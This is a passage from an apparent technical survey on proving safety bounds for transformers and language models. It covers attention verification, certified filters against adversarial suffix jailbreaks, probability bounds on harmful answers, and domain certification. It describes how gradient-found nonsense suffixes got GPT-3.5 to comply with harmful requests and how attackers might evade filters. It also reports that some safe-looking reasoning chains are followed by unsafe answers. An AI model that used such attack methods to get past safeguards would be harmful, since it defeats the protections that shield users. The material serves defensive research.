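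sⱼ = (queryᵢ · keyⱼ)/√k,  aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ),  output = Σⱼ aⱼ valueⱼ,

where k is the number of entries in a key. The score sⱼ measures how relevant token j is to token i, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

A ReLU network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights, whereas an attention head also multiplies functions of the input by each other (queries by keys, and attention weights by values). Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented the first method for verifying transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* and identified these products as a main difficulty. Another difficulty is that every output depends on all the tokens.

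These products can make the output change very fast. Suppose a head receives three tokens, the numbers 0, t and −t, and each token's query, key and value equal the token itself. The head's output for the first token is 0, because all its scores are 0 and the values cancel. If the first token rises to a small number δ, the token t gets more weight than −t, and the output rises to about δ(2t² + 1)/3. The output therefore changes 67 times as fast as the input when t is 10, and 6,667 times as fast when t is 100. No Lipschitz constant covers every t, and Hyunjik Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that dot-product attention in general has none on an unbounded domain. A finite constant exists if the tokens stay within a bounded region, but it may be far above the actual rate of change near a given input.

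This happens because the keys in the example are large, which makes the scores change quickly. The softmax does not cause it, since Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that if no score changes by more than c, the attention weights change by at most c in total, however many tokens there are.

### Bounding a product with planes

Shi and colleagues extend linear relaxation to attention by bounding each product xy between two planes. Suppose that x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

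xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

In the same way, (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives the upper plane

xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

To bound the softmax, the method bounds the exponential of each score and the reciprocal of the sum of these exponentials with straight lines, then bounds the remaining products with planes. It repeats this layer by layer until it has a lower bound on the margin.

The planes can be loose. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the lower plane is −x − y − 1. Suppose that x and y are the same number, as can happen when a token attends to itself. Their product is then a square and never negative, but the plane falls to −3. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that the opposite corner gives another valid lower plane, here x + y − 1. It also falls to −3, but the average of the two planes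 is −1 everywhere, a much better bound. Their program chooses a mixing weight for every product, either by a simple rule or by gradient ascent on the final margin, as α-CROWN chooses slopes for ReLUs.

No mixture can do better than −1 here, because any plane below xy is at or below −1 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and therefore also at their midpoint, (0, 0). The method cannot exclude those corners because it bounds the product without using the fact that x equals y. Ataei proves more generally that methods bounding one operation at a time add up each operation's worst second-order error, even if no single input produces all those errors together.

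Attention weights cause a similar problem. Suppose two tokens both have the value 10 and scores between −1 and 1. The output is always 10 because the weights sum to 1. Interval arithmetic puts each weight between 0.12 and 0.88, so if it bounds each weighted value separately, it gives an output range of 2.4 to 17.6. With ten such tokens, the upper bound rises to 45, and with very long inputs it approaches 74. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes a later verifier that improves precision by adding the constraint that the weights sum to 1.

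As in ReLU networks, these errors grow with every layer.

### The largest transformers with proved bounds

Liu and colleagues tested their program on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language network, and on ten other networks that classify film and restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The deepest of the ten had six layers with vectors of 512 numbers. In each of 1,400 tasks, one word's vector could move within an ℓ1 ball, and the program searched for the largest radius it could certify. On one-layer networks, it did little better than the earlier method of Shi and colleagues. On six-layer networks, it certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, which shows how much precision the earlier method's planes lost with depth. The search took 974 seconds on average for the six-layer network on one dataset, against 11 seconds for the earlier method. The networks they built leave the variance out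 of the normalisation step, so they are easier to bound than standard transformers.

Ataei studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, but bounded only one attention head at a time. His method introduces a new variable for every product of two unknowns and requires the whole table of products to be consistent. In the example with x = y, this is enough to prove that the product is never negative. The table shows how far three methods overestimated a head's largest output when all five tokens it read could move. Each figure is the median overestimate as a percentage of the range over which the output could really vary. (Ataei used a search to estimate the true maximum.)

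| Movement, as a share of each token's length | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

At a movement of 1%, CROWN's error is more than twice the range of the output, so its bound is nearly useless even for a single head. Ataei's bounds are much tighter but take a median of 22 seconds per head to compute, compared with 0.02 seconds or less for CROWN. With 13 tokens instead of five, the median rises to 382 seconds.

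Ataei also examined one full GPT-2 layer followed by a head, looking at the part of the output change that remains after subtracting the best linear approximation. His analysis predicts that any method that bounds one operation at a time will overestimate this part by a median factor of 140. At the smaller radii, CROWN's actual overestimate was 1.3 to 2.3 times the predicted one. A verifier for the whole model would have to carry such errors through all 12 layers.

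These proofs are therefore far from covering current models. The six-layer network of Liu and colleagues has about 9 million parameters, not counting its word vectors, and the competition transformers that Ladner and colleagues describe are smaller still. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion. The proofs also cover only short inputs, and in the work of Liu and colleagues only one word can change. Faster hardware would shorten the running times but would not tighten a bound that is too loose to prove anything.

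### How hard exact bounds are

Loose bounds might reflect poor methods or a problem that is hard in itself. Shi and colleagues call computing the bounds exactly NP-hard, citing the earlier result for ReLU networks, and a transformer usually has a ReLU network in every layer. Ataei proves that attention alone makes the problem hard. Deciding whether one head's output can reach a given value is NP-hard even with two tokens and fixed values, if every entry of both tokens can vary within its own interval.

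The proof uses the score between the two tokens to encode max-cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible connect one group to the other. The score is highest when every entry is at one end of its interval, so choosing the ends amounts to assigning nodes to groups. With a suitable weight matrix, the highest possible score is four times the largest number of connecting edges.

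Approximation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can bound the output of every such head to within 0.5% of its range, even when the score can vary by only 1.12 to 2. Both results concern the worst case over all heads and require the query token to vary along with another token. They also assume that each entry varies within its own interval, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ ball. For ℓ2 balls, Ataei solves one special case efficiently and leaves the general question open.

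If the query is fixed and the other tokens vary independently, the exact maximum is easy to find. Let hⱼ be the contribution of token j's value to the output being measured. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0.

Each term depends on only one token, so an algorithm can maximise the terms separately and then search for the largest λ that the output can reach. The same method works when every word comes from a list of candidates. A sentence of ten words with eight candidates each has over a billion versions, but the algorithm computes only 576 scores between different words, because it pairs each of the query word's eight candidates with the 72 candidates for the other nine words. The method works for one head applied directly to the words, but in later layers every vector depends on all the words, so the vectors no longer vary independently.

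Verification can even be impossible when input length is unlimited. In 2024, Marco Sälzer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every idealised transformer with exact arithmetic, whether some input produces a given kind of output. The question becomes decidable with fixed-precision numbers, but they identified cases where the time needed grows at least exponentially.

### Why a norm ball has little meaning for text

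Suppose a verifier certified a radius around the vector for the word "good" in a large language model. The certificate would cover every vector within that radius, but an attacker who types text can only choose vectors that belong to tokens. If no other token lies within the radius, the certificate covers no change of wording. If the radius is large enough to include "great", it may also include "bad", since words used in similar contexts often have similar vectors.

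A certified radius can remove concern about synonym substitution, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but only for synonyms whose vectors lie inside the certified ball. The radii are still useful for comparing words within a sentence. Shi and colleagues report that their bounds consistently reflect which words matter most for the predicted sentiment.

A specification about text can instead list the permitted changes. For synonym substitution, each word has a fixed list of replacements, and the precondition covers every sentence they can form. In 2019, two groups, led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang, trained older types of network with interval arithmetic to make them certifiable against substitutions. A verifier can enclose the vectors of a word's synonyms in a box and calculate bounds over it, although the box also contains many vectors that belong to no word. In 2020, Mao Ye and colleagues used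 smoothing. Their classifier labels many copies of a sentence, each with random words replaced by synonyms, and returns the most common label. Both guarantees depend on the list of synonyms, which may omit a harmless synonym or include a word that changes the meaning.

Edit distance counts inserted, deleted and replaced tokens, so it needs no list of synonyms. But small edits describe attacks on chatbots poorly. An attacker who wants instructions for making a bomb does not have to hide the change from a human reader and can add a string of nonsense longer than the request. Automated attacks find such strings by trial and error, guided by the model's gradients. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which 20-token suffixes made GPT-3.5 comply with up to 84% of harmful requests.

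### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues protect a language model with a filter, a separate classifier that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. Their procedure, erase-and-check, applies the filter to the full prompt, then to the prompt with its last token removed, with its last two removed, and so on, up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure treats the prompt as harmful.

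Suppose that a harmful request P has 10 tokens, an attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens, and d is 20. The filter sees all 30 tokens, then 29, and so on down to 10. The last version is exactly P. If the filter recognises P as harmful on its own, the attack must fail, whatever the 20 added tokens are. The same holds for every suffix of at most d tokens, so

detection rate on attacked prompts ≥ the filter's detection rate on the original harmful prompts.

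The proof does not depend on the filter's internal structure, and the filter itself can be fragile. Researchers can measure the guaranteed detection rate by testing the filter on ordinary harmful prompts, without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues used requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Llama 2, a general language model told to act as a filter, detected 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small network they trained for the task, detected all 120 requests held back for testing. Without erase-and-check, an automated attack that added 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

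These rates are themselves estimates. Detecting 120 out of 120 requests shows only that the true rate is above 97.5%, at 95% confidence by the Clopper–Pearson method. This bound applies only to requests like those in AdvBench, which was also the source of the training examples.

A filter that flagged every prompt would have a guaranteed detection rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the share of harmless prompts that the procedure accepts. Increasing d does not lower the guaranteed rate, but it can lower that share, because each additional check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts independently, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The measured losses were much smaller, probably because the shortened versions are nearly the same text and DistilBERT's training included shortened harmless prompts.

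Kumar and colleagues also cover attackers who insert one block of tokens anywhere in the prompt, or scatter single tokens throughout it. The procedure must then erase every possible block or set of tokens. The table gives the number of filter runs for a prompt of 30 tokens with d = 20, followed by the published results for DistilBERT.

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Filter runs, 30 tokens, d = 20 | Largest d tested | Harmless prompts accepted | Time per prompt |
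|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 21 | 30 | at least 98% | not stated |
| In one block anywhere | 411 | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
| Scattered anywhere | 1.05 billion | 6 | 99.2% | 28 s |

The 120 harmless test prompts came from ChatGPT. Two were rejected, which is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 5%. Real users also ask about poisons, weapons and crime for legitimate reasons, which makes their prompts harder to classify.

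Kumar and colleagues also tried faster versions of the defence that give no guarantee. One applied the filter to a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still detected more than 90% of attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The random sample includes the original request only about 30% of the time, so most detections must have come from prompts that still contained part of the suffix. The attack they tested is therefore easy to disrupt, but an attacker who knew about this defence might find a suffix that keeps working when shortened.

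The guarantee covers only additions of at most d tokens, and an attacker can add more. It also requires the original request to remain intact inside the prompt. If the attacker rephrases the request, translates it or replaces one of its words, erasing tokens may never produce a text that the filter flags. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work. The certificate also covers only the label on a prompt, and a prompt that looks harmless may still lead the model to give a harmful answer.

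### Deleting tokens at random

Smoothing can also protect against inserted tokens if it uses random deletion instead of Gaussian noise. Suppose the classifier deletes each token with probability q before labelling the text, and an attacker has inserted r tokens. The deletion removes all the inserted tokens with probability qʳ, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as randomly shortened copies of the original. If a share p of the original's shortened copies are flagged, at least a share p·qʳ of the attacked text's shortened copies are flagged too.

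Random deletion works well for long inputs. In 2023, Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues applied it to a malware detector and reported a certified accuracy of 91% against any 128 single-byte edits. Program files are so long that the detector can still classify them after losing almost all their bytes. Prompts are much shorter. With p = 99%, keeping a majority after 20 insertions requires deleting at least 96.6% of the tokens, which leaves an average of one token from a 30-token request.

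Erase-and-check avoids this loss because it rejects a prompt if any version is flagged. A smoothed filter could also set its threshold below half. If it deletes half the tokens and the attacker inserts five, at least 3% of the copies of a harmful prompt are still flagged, so a threshold of 3% would keep the guarantee. But then a harmless prompt would pass only if fewer than 3% of its shortened copies were flagged.

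SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses are harmful. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once enough of its characters change. This was roughly true of the adversarial suffixes they tested, but an attacker can look for one that still works after such changes, so the guarantee is weaker than a certificate against every suffix.

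In 2025, Huanran Chen and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds for several randomised defences by treating the attacker's best strategy as a knapsack problem, which involves filling a limited space with the most valuable set of items. For one of these defences, they certified safety against an average of about two replaced tokens or a suffix of about six tokens, well short of the 20-token suffixes of 2023.

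### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The methods above for bounding transformers all treat the trained weights as arbitrary numbers. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues asked whether knowing the algorithm a network has learned can make a proof shorter. They used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out that algorithm from the weights.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the number of runs grows exponentially with list length. The networks have a single attention head and no feed-forward layers. The head gives larger numbers more attention and copies the number it attends to.

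This structure makes a shorter proof possible. The lead of the right answer over a wrong one is a contribution d from the last number in the list, plus the average of contributions vⱼ from all the numbers, weighted by attention. Because the exponentials are positive, the lead is positive exactly when

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(vⱼ + d) > 0.

When the last number and the largest number are fixed, each of the other numbers adds its own term, as in Ataei's exact method for a fixed query. The proof can therefore use the worst choice for each position separately. If it also uses the worst rival answer for each contribution separately, it has to cover only 64³ = 262,144 triples of numbers.

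This shorter proof gives a looser bound. If the worst choice makes the sum negative, the proof cannot count any list in that group as correct, although the network may get nearly all of them right. A still shorter proof could replace the table of attention scores with the rule "larger numbers score higher" and a limit on deviations from it, but it must assume the worst deviations everywhere. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy. Among proofs of a given length, those based on a more faithful account of the network gave tighter bounds.

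Later work extended this approach to other small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that learned to compose permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied transformers that perform modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed limit. They explained the feed-forward layer as approximating an integral, which let them bound its behaviour without considering each neuron on each input.

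Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle is the part of the weights that no explanation accounts for. This part looks like random noise, and its effects mostly cancel when the network runs. A sum of 1,024 random terms, each +1 or −1, is typically about 32 in size, but a proof that uses only the size of each term has to allow for a sum as large as 1,024. When several matrices of this noise are multiplied together, the allowances multiply too. Examining every entry and combination would avoid this, but it would make the proof long again.

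Much more of the computation in a language model is unexplained, and it is impossible to check every prompt, even if prompts are short. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for example, allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. The toy tasks also have a known right answer for every input, but most questions put to a language model do not.

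## Bounding how often a language model gives a harmful answer

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Almost any text has a nonzero probability, so a harmful answer to a given prompt is usually possible. It is therefore more useful to ask how probable harmful answers are in total.

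Answering that question requires an oracle, a fixed procedure that reads a finished answer and decides whether it violates the property. For a given prompt, let P be the total probability of all answers that satisfy the property. The chance of a violation each time someone sends the prompt is then 1 − P. To bound P, a verifier needs only next-token probabilities from the model, so it avoids the loose bounds on attention described in the previous section. A larger model makes each run slower but does not add possible answers. However, the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, which makes P hard to bound.

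### Adding up the answers

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds P for one prompt by building a tree of partial answers. Suppose a prompt asks for someone's private email address, and the oracle flags any answer that contains it. After a few runs, the tree holds a finished refusal with probability 0.6, a finished answer that reveals the address with probability 0.1, and the unfinished answer "Her address is" with probability 0.3. The refusal means that P is at least 0.6, and the leak means that it is at most 0.9. The exact value depends on how the unfinished answer continues.

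One more run gives the probabilities of the next token after "Her address is". Suppose it is "private" with probability 0.7, the address with probability 0.2 and something else with probability 0.1, and that the first two end the answer. Then 0.21 moves to the satisfying side and 0.06 to the violating side, while 0.03 stays unfinished. The interval for P shrinks from [0.6, 0.9] to [0.81, 0.84]. In general,

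probability of satisfying answers found ≤ P ≤ 1 − probability of violating answers found,

and the gap between the two bounds is the probability that the search has not yet settled. This is branch and bound again, with sets of answers in place of regions of the input space. The result has no confidence level, because the program adds up probabilities that the model has computed instead of estimating them from samples.

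BEAVER always extends the unfinished answer with the highest probability, and stops when none has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. No verifier that builds the tree one run at a time can reach this point in fewer runs. Extending an answer never raises its probability, so every such verifier has to extend all the unfinished answers above ε, and BEAVER extends only those. Partial answers of the same length exclude each other, so fewer than 1/ε of each length can have a probability above ε. With a tolerance of 0.001 and answers of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore takes at most 32,000 runs.

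The tolerance applies to each unsettled answer separately, so a large number of unlikely ones can still add up to a wide gap. For example, 300 unsettled answers with a probability of 0.0008 each leave a gap of 0.24. Because a vocabulary can have 150,000 tokens, the program also ignores the least likely ones at each step. It adds their probability to the upper bound, so the bound stays valid.

### Results for five open models

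The 2026 revision of *BEAVER* covers five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters and three tasks with 300 prompts each. Every prompt combines a request from an existing test set with a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text) that presses the model to misbehave.

In the privacy task, the model sees five names with email addresses and then a sixth name. The oracle flags any answer that contains one of 3,294 addresses from Enron's emails. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program that is cut off just before a line known to be insecure, and the oracle is a set of rules for spotting insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model completes a sentence, and the oracle is Detoxify, a classifier that scores text for toxicity. Answers are at most 16 tokens long in the privacy task and 32 in the other two.

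Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if P is provably below 0.9, meaning more than one answer in ten violates the property. They call it safe if P is provably at least 0.9, and open if the bounds leave both possible.

| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
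| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |
| Average runs per prompt | 19 | 1,139 | 538 |
| Average time per prompt | 3.5 s | 133 s | 123 s |

"Safe" is a weak label here, because if a thousand people send a prompt labelled safe, up to a hundred could still get a violation. Results also differ by task, with Qwen3-4B having the fewest risky prompts for toxicity but nearly as many as Gemma-3-12B for code.

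Almost half of the code prompts stayed open, because code can continue in many ways that each have a small probability. For Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of open code prompts from 176 to 99 but took 28 times as many runs. Most of the newly settled prompts were safe.

The method checks only very short answers. It treats an answer as finished at 32 tokens, so one that turns harmful at the 33rd still counts as satisfying the property. Longer answers have many more possible continuations, and the researchers name search-space explosion as a limitation. The method also requires the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders cannot apply it to a model they can reach only through an interface that returns text.

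The bounds in the table apply to sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities. Many services use a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and exclude unlikely tokens. With one such setting, the number of open code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9 and the number of safe ones rose from 53 to 189, while the number of risky ones barely changed, from 103 to 102. A service therefore needs a certificate for its own settings. Even with identical settings, between three and six of the 300 prompts changed category between two runs because the computed probabilities varied slightly. The proof is exact for one set of computed probabilities, but another machine may compute different ones, as with the rounding errors in image classifiers.

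### Is sampling really worse?

Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER with a verifier that draws whole answers at random and adds the exact probability of each new answer to either a satisfying or a violating total. On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the runs. The sampling verifier is inefficient because it generates a full answer on every draw, and repeated answers add no information.

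This comparison sets an unusual standard for sampling by requiring the baseline, too, to give bounds that are certain. The Clopper–Pearson interval needs far fewer answers. If three out of five sampled answers violate the property, the chance of a violation is above 18% at 95% confidence, which is enough to call the prompt risky. Those five answers take at most 160 runs, compared with BEAVER's average of 595 on toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B. Calling a prompt safe at 95% confidence takes 29 answers without a violation, or at most 928 runs. This also works for prompts with thousands of unlikely continuations, which BEAVER leaves undecided.

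BEAVER has the advantage that its verdicts contain no sampling error. By contrast, 300 separate sampling-based tests at 95% confidence could give up to 15 wrong verdicts on average. Such errors hardly matter for a rough picture of a model's behaviour, but they would matter to a developer who wants to approve each prompt individually.

### Answers that depart from the reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and people sometimes judge a model's safety by reading the chain. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether the answer follows from the chain. For each task, they used ten prompts and sampled 50 chains per prompt from two reasoning models, then used BEAVER to bound the probability of a violation in the answer given each chain.

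| Model and task | Chains judged safe | Of these, followed by a risky answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

A toxicity chain counted as safe if it ended in a decision to refuse, and a code chain counted as safe if the oracle accepted the last piece of code in it. In the code cases that the researchers inspected, the code in the chain stopped before the insecure line, which appeared only in the answer. The high figures for code therefore don't show that the models reversed a decision between chain and answer. Reading the chain would have missed the problem because the draft was incomplete. The low toxicity figures also need careful interpretation, since most answers that followed a refusing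 chain were open rather than safe. A refusal can take many forms, each with a probability below the tolerance. Of the 301 refusing chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, only one led to an answer that BEAVER could prove safe.

### A bound that can show only danger

BEAVER examines likely answers first, so it can stop before it reaches violations that are individually very rare. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for those violations directly. For a given prompt, they collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers from an unrestricted model. They run the model under test on these answers, average its internal activations over each group, and treat the difference between the averages as a direction that signals harm. Their program then extends the partial answer with the best score. The score combines the partial answer's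 probability with how closely its activations point in that direction.

When the oracle flags a partial answer as harmful, the program adds that answer's probability to a running total and stops extending it. A flagged answer must stay flagged whatever text follows, so every continuation of it is also harmful. No complete answer can begin with two different flagged partial answers, so the total counts nothing twice and is a valid lower bound on the probability of harm. If the direction guiding the search turned out to be meaningless, the search would find fewer harmful answers, and the bound would be lower but still valid.

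In one experiment, the prompt asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, how to make an explosive, and the oracle flagged any answer that named one of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced about 70 answers, none of them flagged, which gave a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of a flagged answer. With the same budget, the search proved that this probability was at least 0.00004%.

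Together, the two methods place the true probability between four in ten million and one in twenty. More searching can only raise the lower bound. The search can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe, because harmful answers may lie in the part of the tree that it skipped.

Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of this search on two models, with 50 prompts per task. For the two models, the search proved 12 and 13 code prompts risky, while BEAVER proved 19 and 18. On the toxicity task, the search proved 6 and 20 prompts risky, while BEAVER proved 8 and 47. These results use the 10% threshold, where likely answers decide the result. Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer events, and the comparison doesn't show which program is better at finding those.

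### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

A bound for one prompt does not apply to other prompts. To estimate how many prompts are risky in a larger, precisely described collection, Wadhwa and colleagues treat their 300 prompts per task as a random sample from it, count the risky ones and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval. At 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy collection are risky for each of the five models. For toxicity, the lower limits range from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

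These intervals count open prompts as not risky, so the true share of risky prompts could be above their upper ends. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the interval runs from 14% to 23%, but 104 of the 300 prompts were open. If all 104 were risky, the upper limit would be about 58%.

Isha Chaudhary and colleagues had earlier certified bias and reading comprehension with a simpler procedure, which repeatedly draws a random prompt, samples an answer and judges it. *Lumos* (2025) contains several certificates of this kind, including one for medical questions built from a database of drugs and diseases. For each of 1,000 questions, the procedure picks a random drug, a disease it treats and another for which doctors should not prescribe it. It then asks which of four drugs treats the first disease but should not be prescribed for the second. If a model answered 900 correctly, its accuracy across all the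 questions the procedure could generate would be at least 88% at 95% confidence.

These certificates no longer hold when users' prompts differ from the sampled ones. Suppose a model violates a rule on at most 1% of a collection of English prompts. If a tenth of the prompts in use are in another language, and the model violates the rule on 30% of those, the overall rate can reach 3.9%. A limit on the total variation distance between the sampled and actual prompt distributions would give a valid bound, as it does for image classifiers, but nobody knows how far next month's prompts will be from today's.

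The collection can also be narrower than its name suggests. All 10,000 prompts in the privacy collection use variations of a single persona, with extra instructions inserted at random. The 42% figure therefore describes that persona, and another could give a much higher or lower result. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), which tests how models choose among software tools, ties its certificate to a named distribution. Its main result is an upper limit on the success rate, based on 1,000 trials, so it too can reveal a weakness but not prove reliability.

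### Failure rates below one in a million

A service that answers ten requests a second handles 864,000 a day, so even a failure rate of one in a million means a failure almost every day. Under the Clopper–Pearson method, showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and more if any trial fails. Tests of the knapsack bounds from the previous section give an idea of the computation involved. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Huanran Chen and colleagues, reports that each configuration took a million samples for each of 50 prompts, and that the full set of tests ran for about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

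Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer trials. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a harmful answer for many prompts and extrapolated how the highest probability rises with the number of prompts. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts gives a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the worst of 10,000 prompts does so once in 10,000. The trend then predicts that the worst of a million prompts will do so once in a hundred. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied small language models. One of their methods fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates the chance of a rare output from the distribution's tail.

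Nazeri and colleagues object that these methods give estimates without guaranteeing their accuracy. A trend among ordinary prompts can't reveal a rare phrase that triggers completely different behaviour, such as the trigger for a backdoor. Still, a developer who expects a hundred million requests has to use a few thousand tests to estimate how often the model will give a harmful answer, and an extrapolation that has predicted past results well is better than none.

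Another approach, importance sampling, gives estimates that are correct on average. Rico Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers often, and then correct for the difference in probabilities. If an answer has a probability of 0.01 in the unsafe version and 0.00000001 in the real model, each appearance counts as a millionth of a failure. But if the real model's most likely harmful answer is rare in the unsafe version, a typical sample misses it and the estimate is far too low.

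### A bound that holds for every prompt

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on the probability of off-topic answers from systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot for medical questions. The bound holds for any prompt, whereas erase-and-check covers only prompts with a limited number of added tokens.

Their algorithm, VALID, adds a second, much smaller language model called the guide. The developers train the guide only on text about the permitted topic, and it never sees the user's prompt. Let L(y|x) be the probability that the main model gives answer y to prompt x, G(y) the probability that the guide assigns to y, and N the number of tokens in y. The system draws an answer from the main model and releases it only if

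L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where k is a threshold that the developer chooses. Otherwise it draws again, and after T failed attempts it refuses to answer.

The proof takes a few lines. In any one attempt, the system can release y only if the main model draws it, which happens with probability L(y|x), and only if y passes the test. If y passes, L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). If it fails, the probability of releasing it is zero. Adding up at most T attempts gives

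probability of releasing y ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt.

For answers of 20 tokens, with k = 5 and one attempt, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ · 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, if the guide gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 1/1,024. If the guide gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 1/8, the formula gives 2⁴⁰, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1. An attacker gains nothing by finding a prompt that makes the main model very likely to give the off-topic answer, because that answer passes the test only when the main model was extremely unlikely to produce it.

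### What domain certification restricts and costs

The bound applies to each exact answer separately, but an attacker will usually accept any wording. A text with two interchangeable words in each of 17 places has 131,072 versions. If each had a bound of 0.00001, the bounds would add up to more than 1 and so would not limit the chance of getting any one of the versions. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the sum over all unwanted answers. Sampling from the guide would not help either, because for the 20-token answers above, the guide's total probability for unwanted text would have to be provably below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which no feasible sample can show.

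They instead report the highest bound over a finite set of off-topic test answers. They suggest that a service handling ten requests a second could aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one unwanted answer from such a set per year. That calculation works for a single answer, but for a set of 10,000 answers, the same bound would allow up to 10,000 times as many unwanted answers per year.

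In the medical experiment, the main model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. The off-topic answers came from general-knowledge questions. As an ordinary filter, the test could reject 99% of the off-topic answers while refusing 1% of the medical ones. Proving a lower bound requires a stricter threshold, which makes the system refuse more medical answers. To bring the bound below 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic test answer, the system had to refuse 15% of the medical answers. Its score on a benchmark of medical questions, which counts a refused answer as wrong, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the score was 47.7%.

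Allowing more attempts per request can recover some of the refused answers, and the bound rises only in proportion to the number of attempts, T. A better guide might also reduce refusals, though training one requires enough text drawn only from the permitted topic.

An answer can stay on topic and still be harmful. A guide trained on medical text gives similar probabilities to "take this with alcohol" and "do not take this with alcohol", so the system may release dangerous medical advice. Because the guide does not take the prompt into account, the system may also release an answer that is wrong for the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" to a question about tax reports could give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. The guarantee applies only to the whole system, and anyone who has the main model's weights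 can run that model without the guide.

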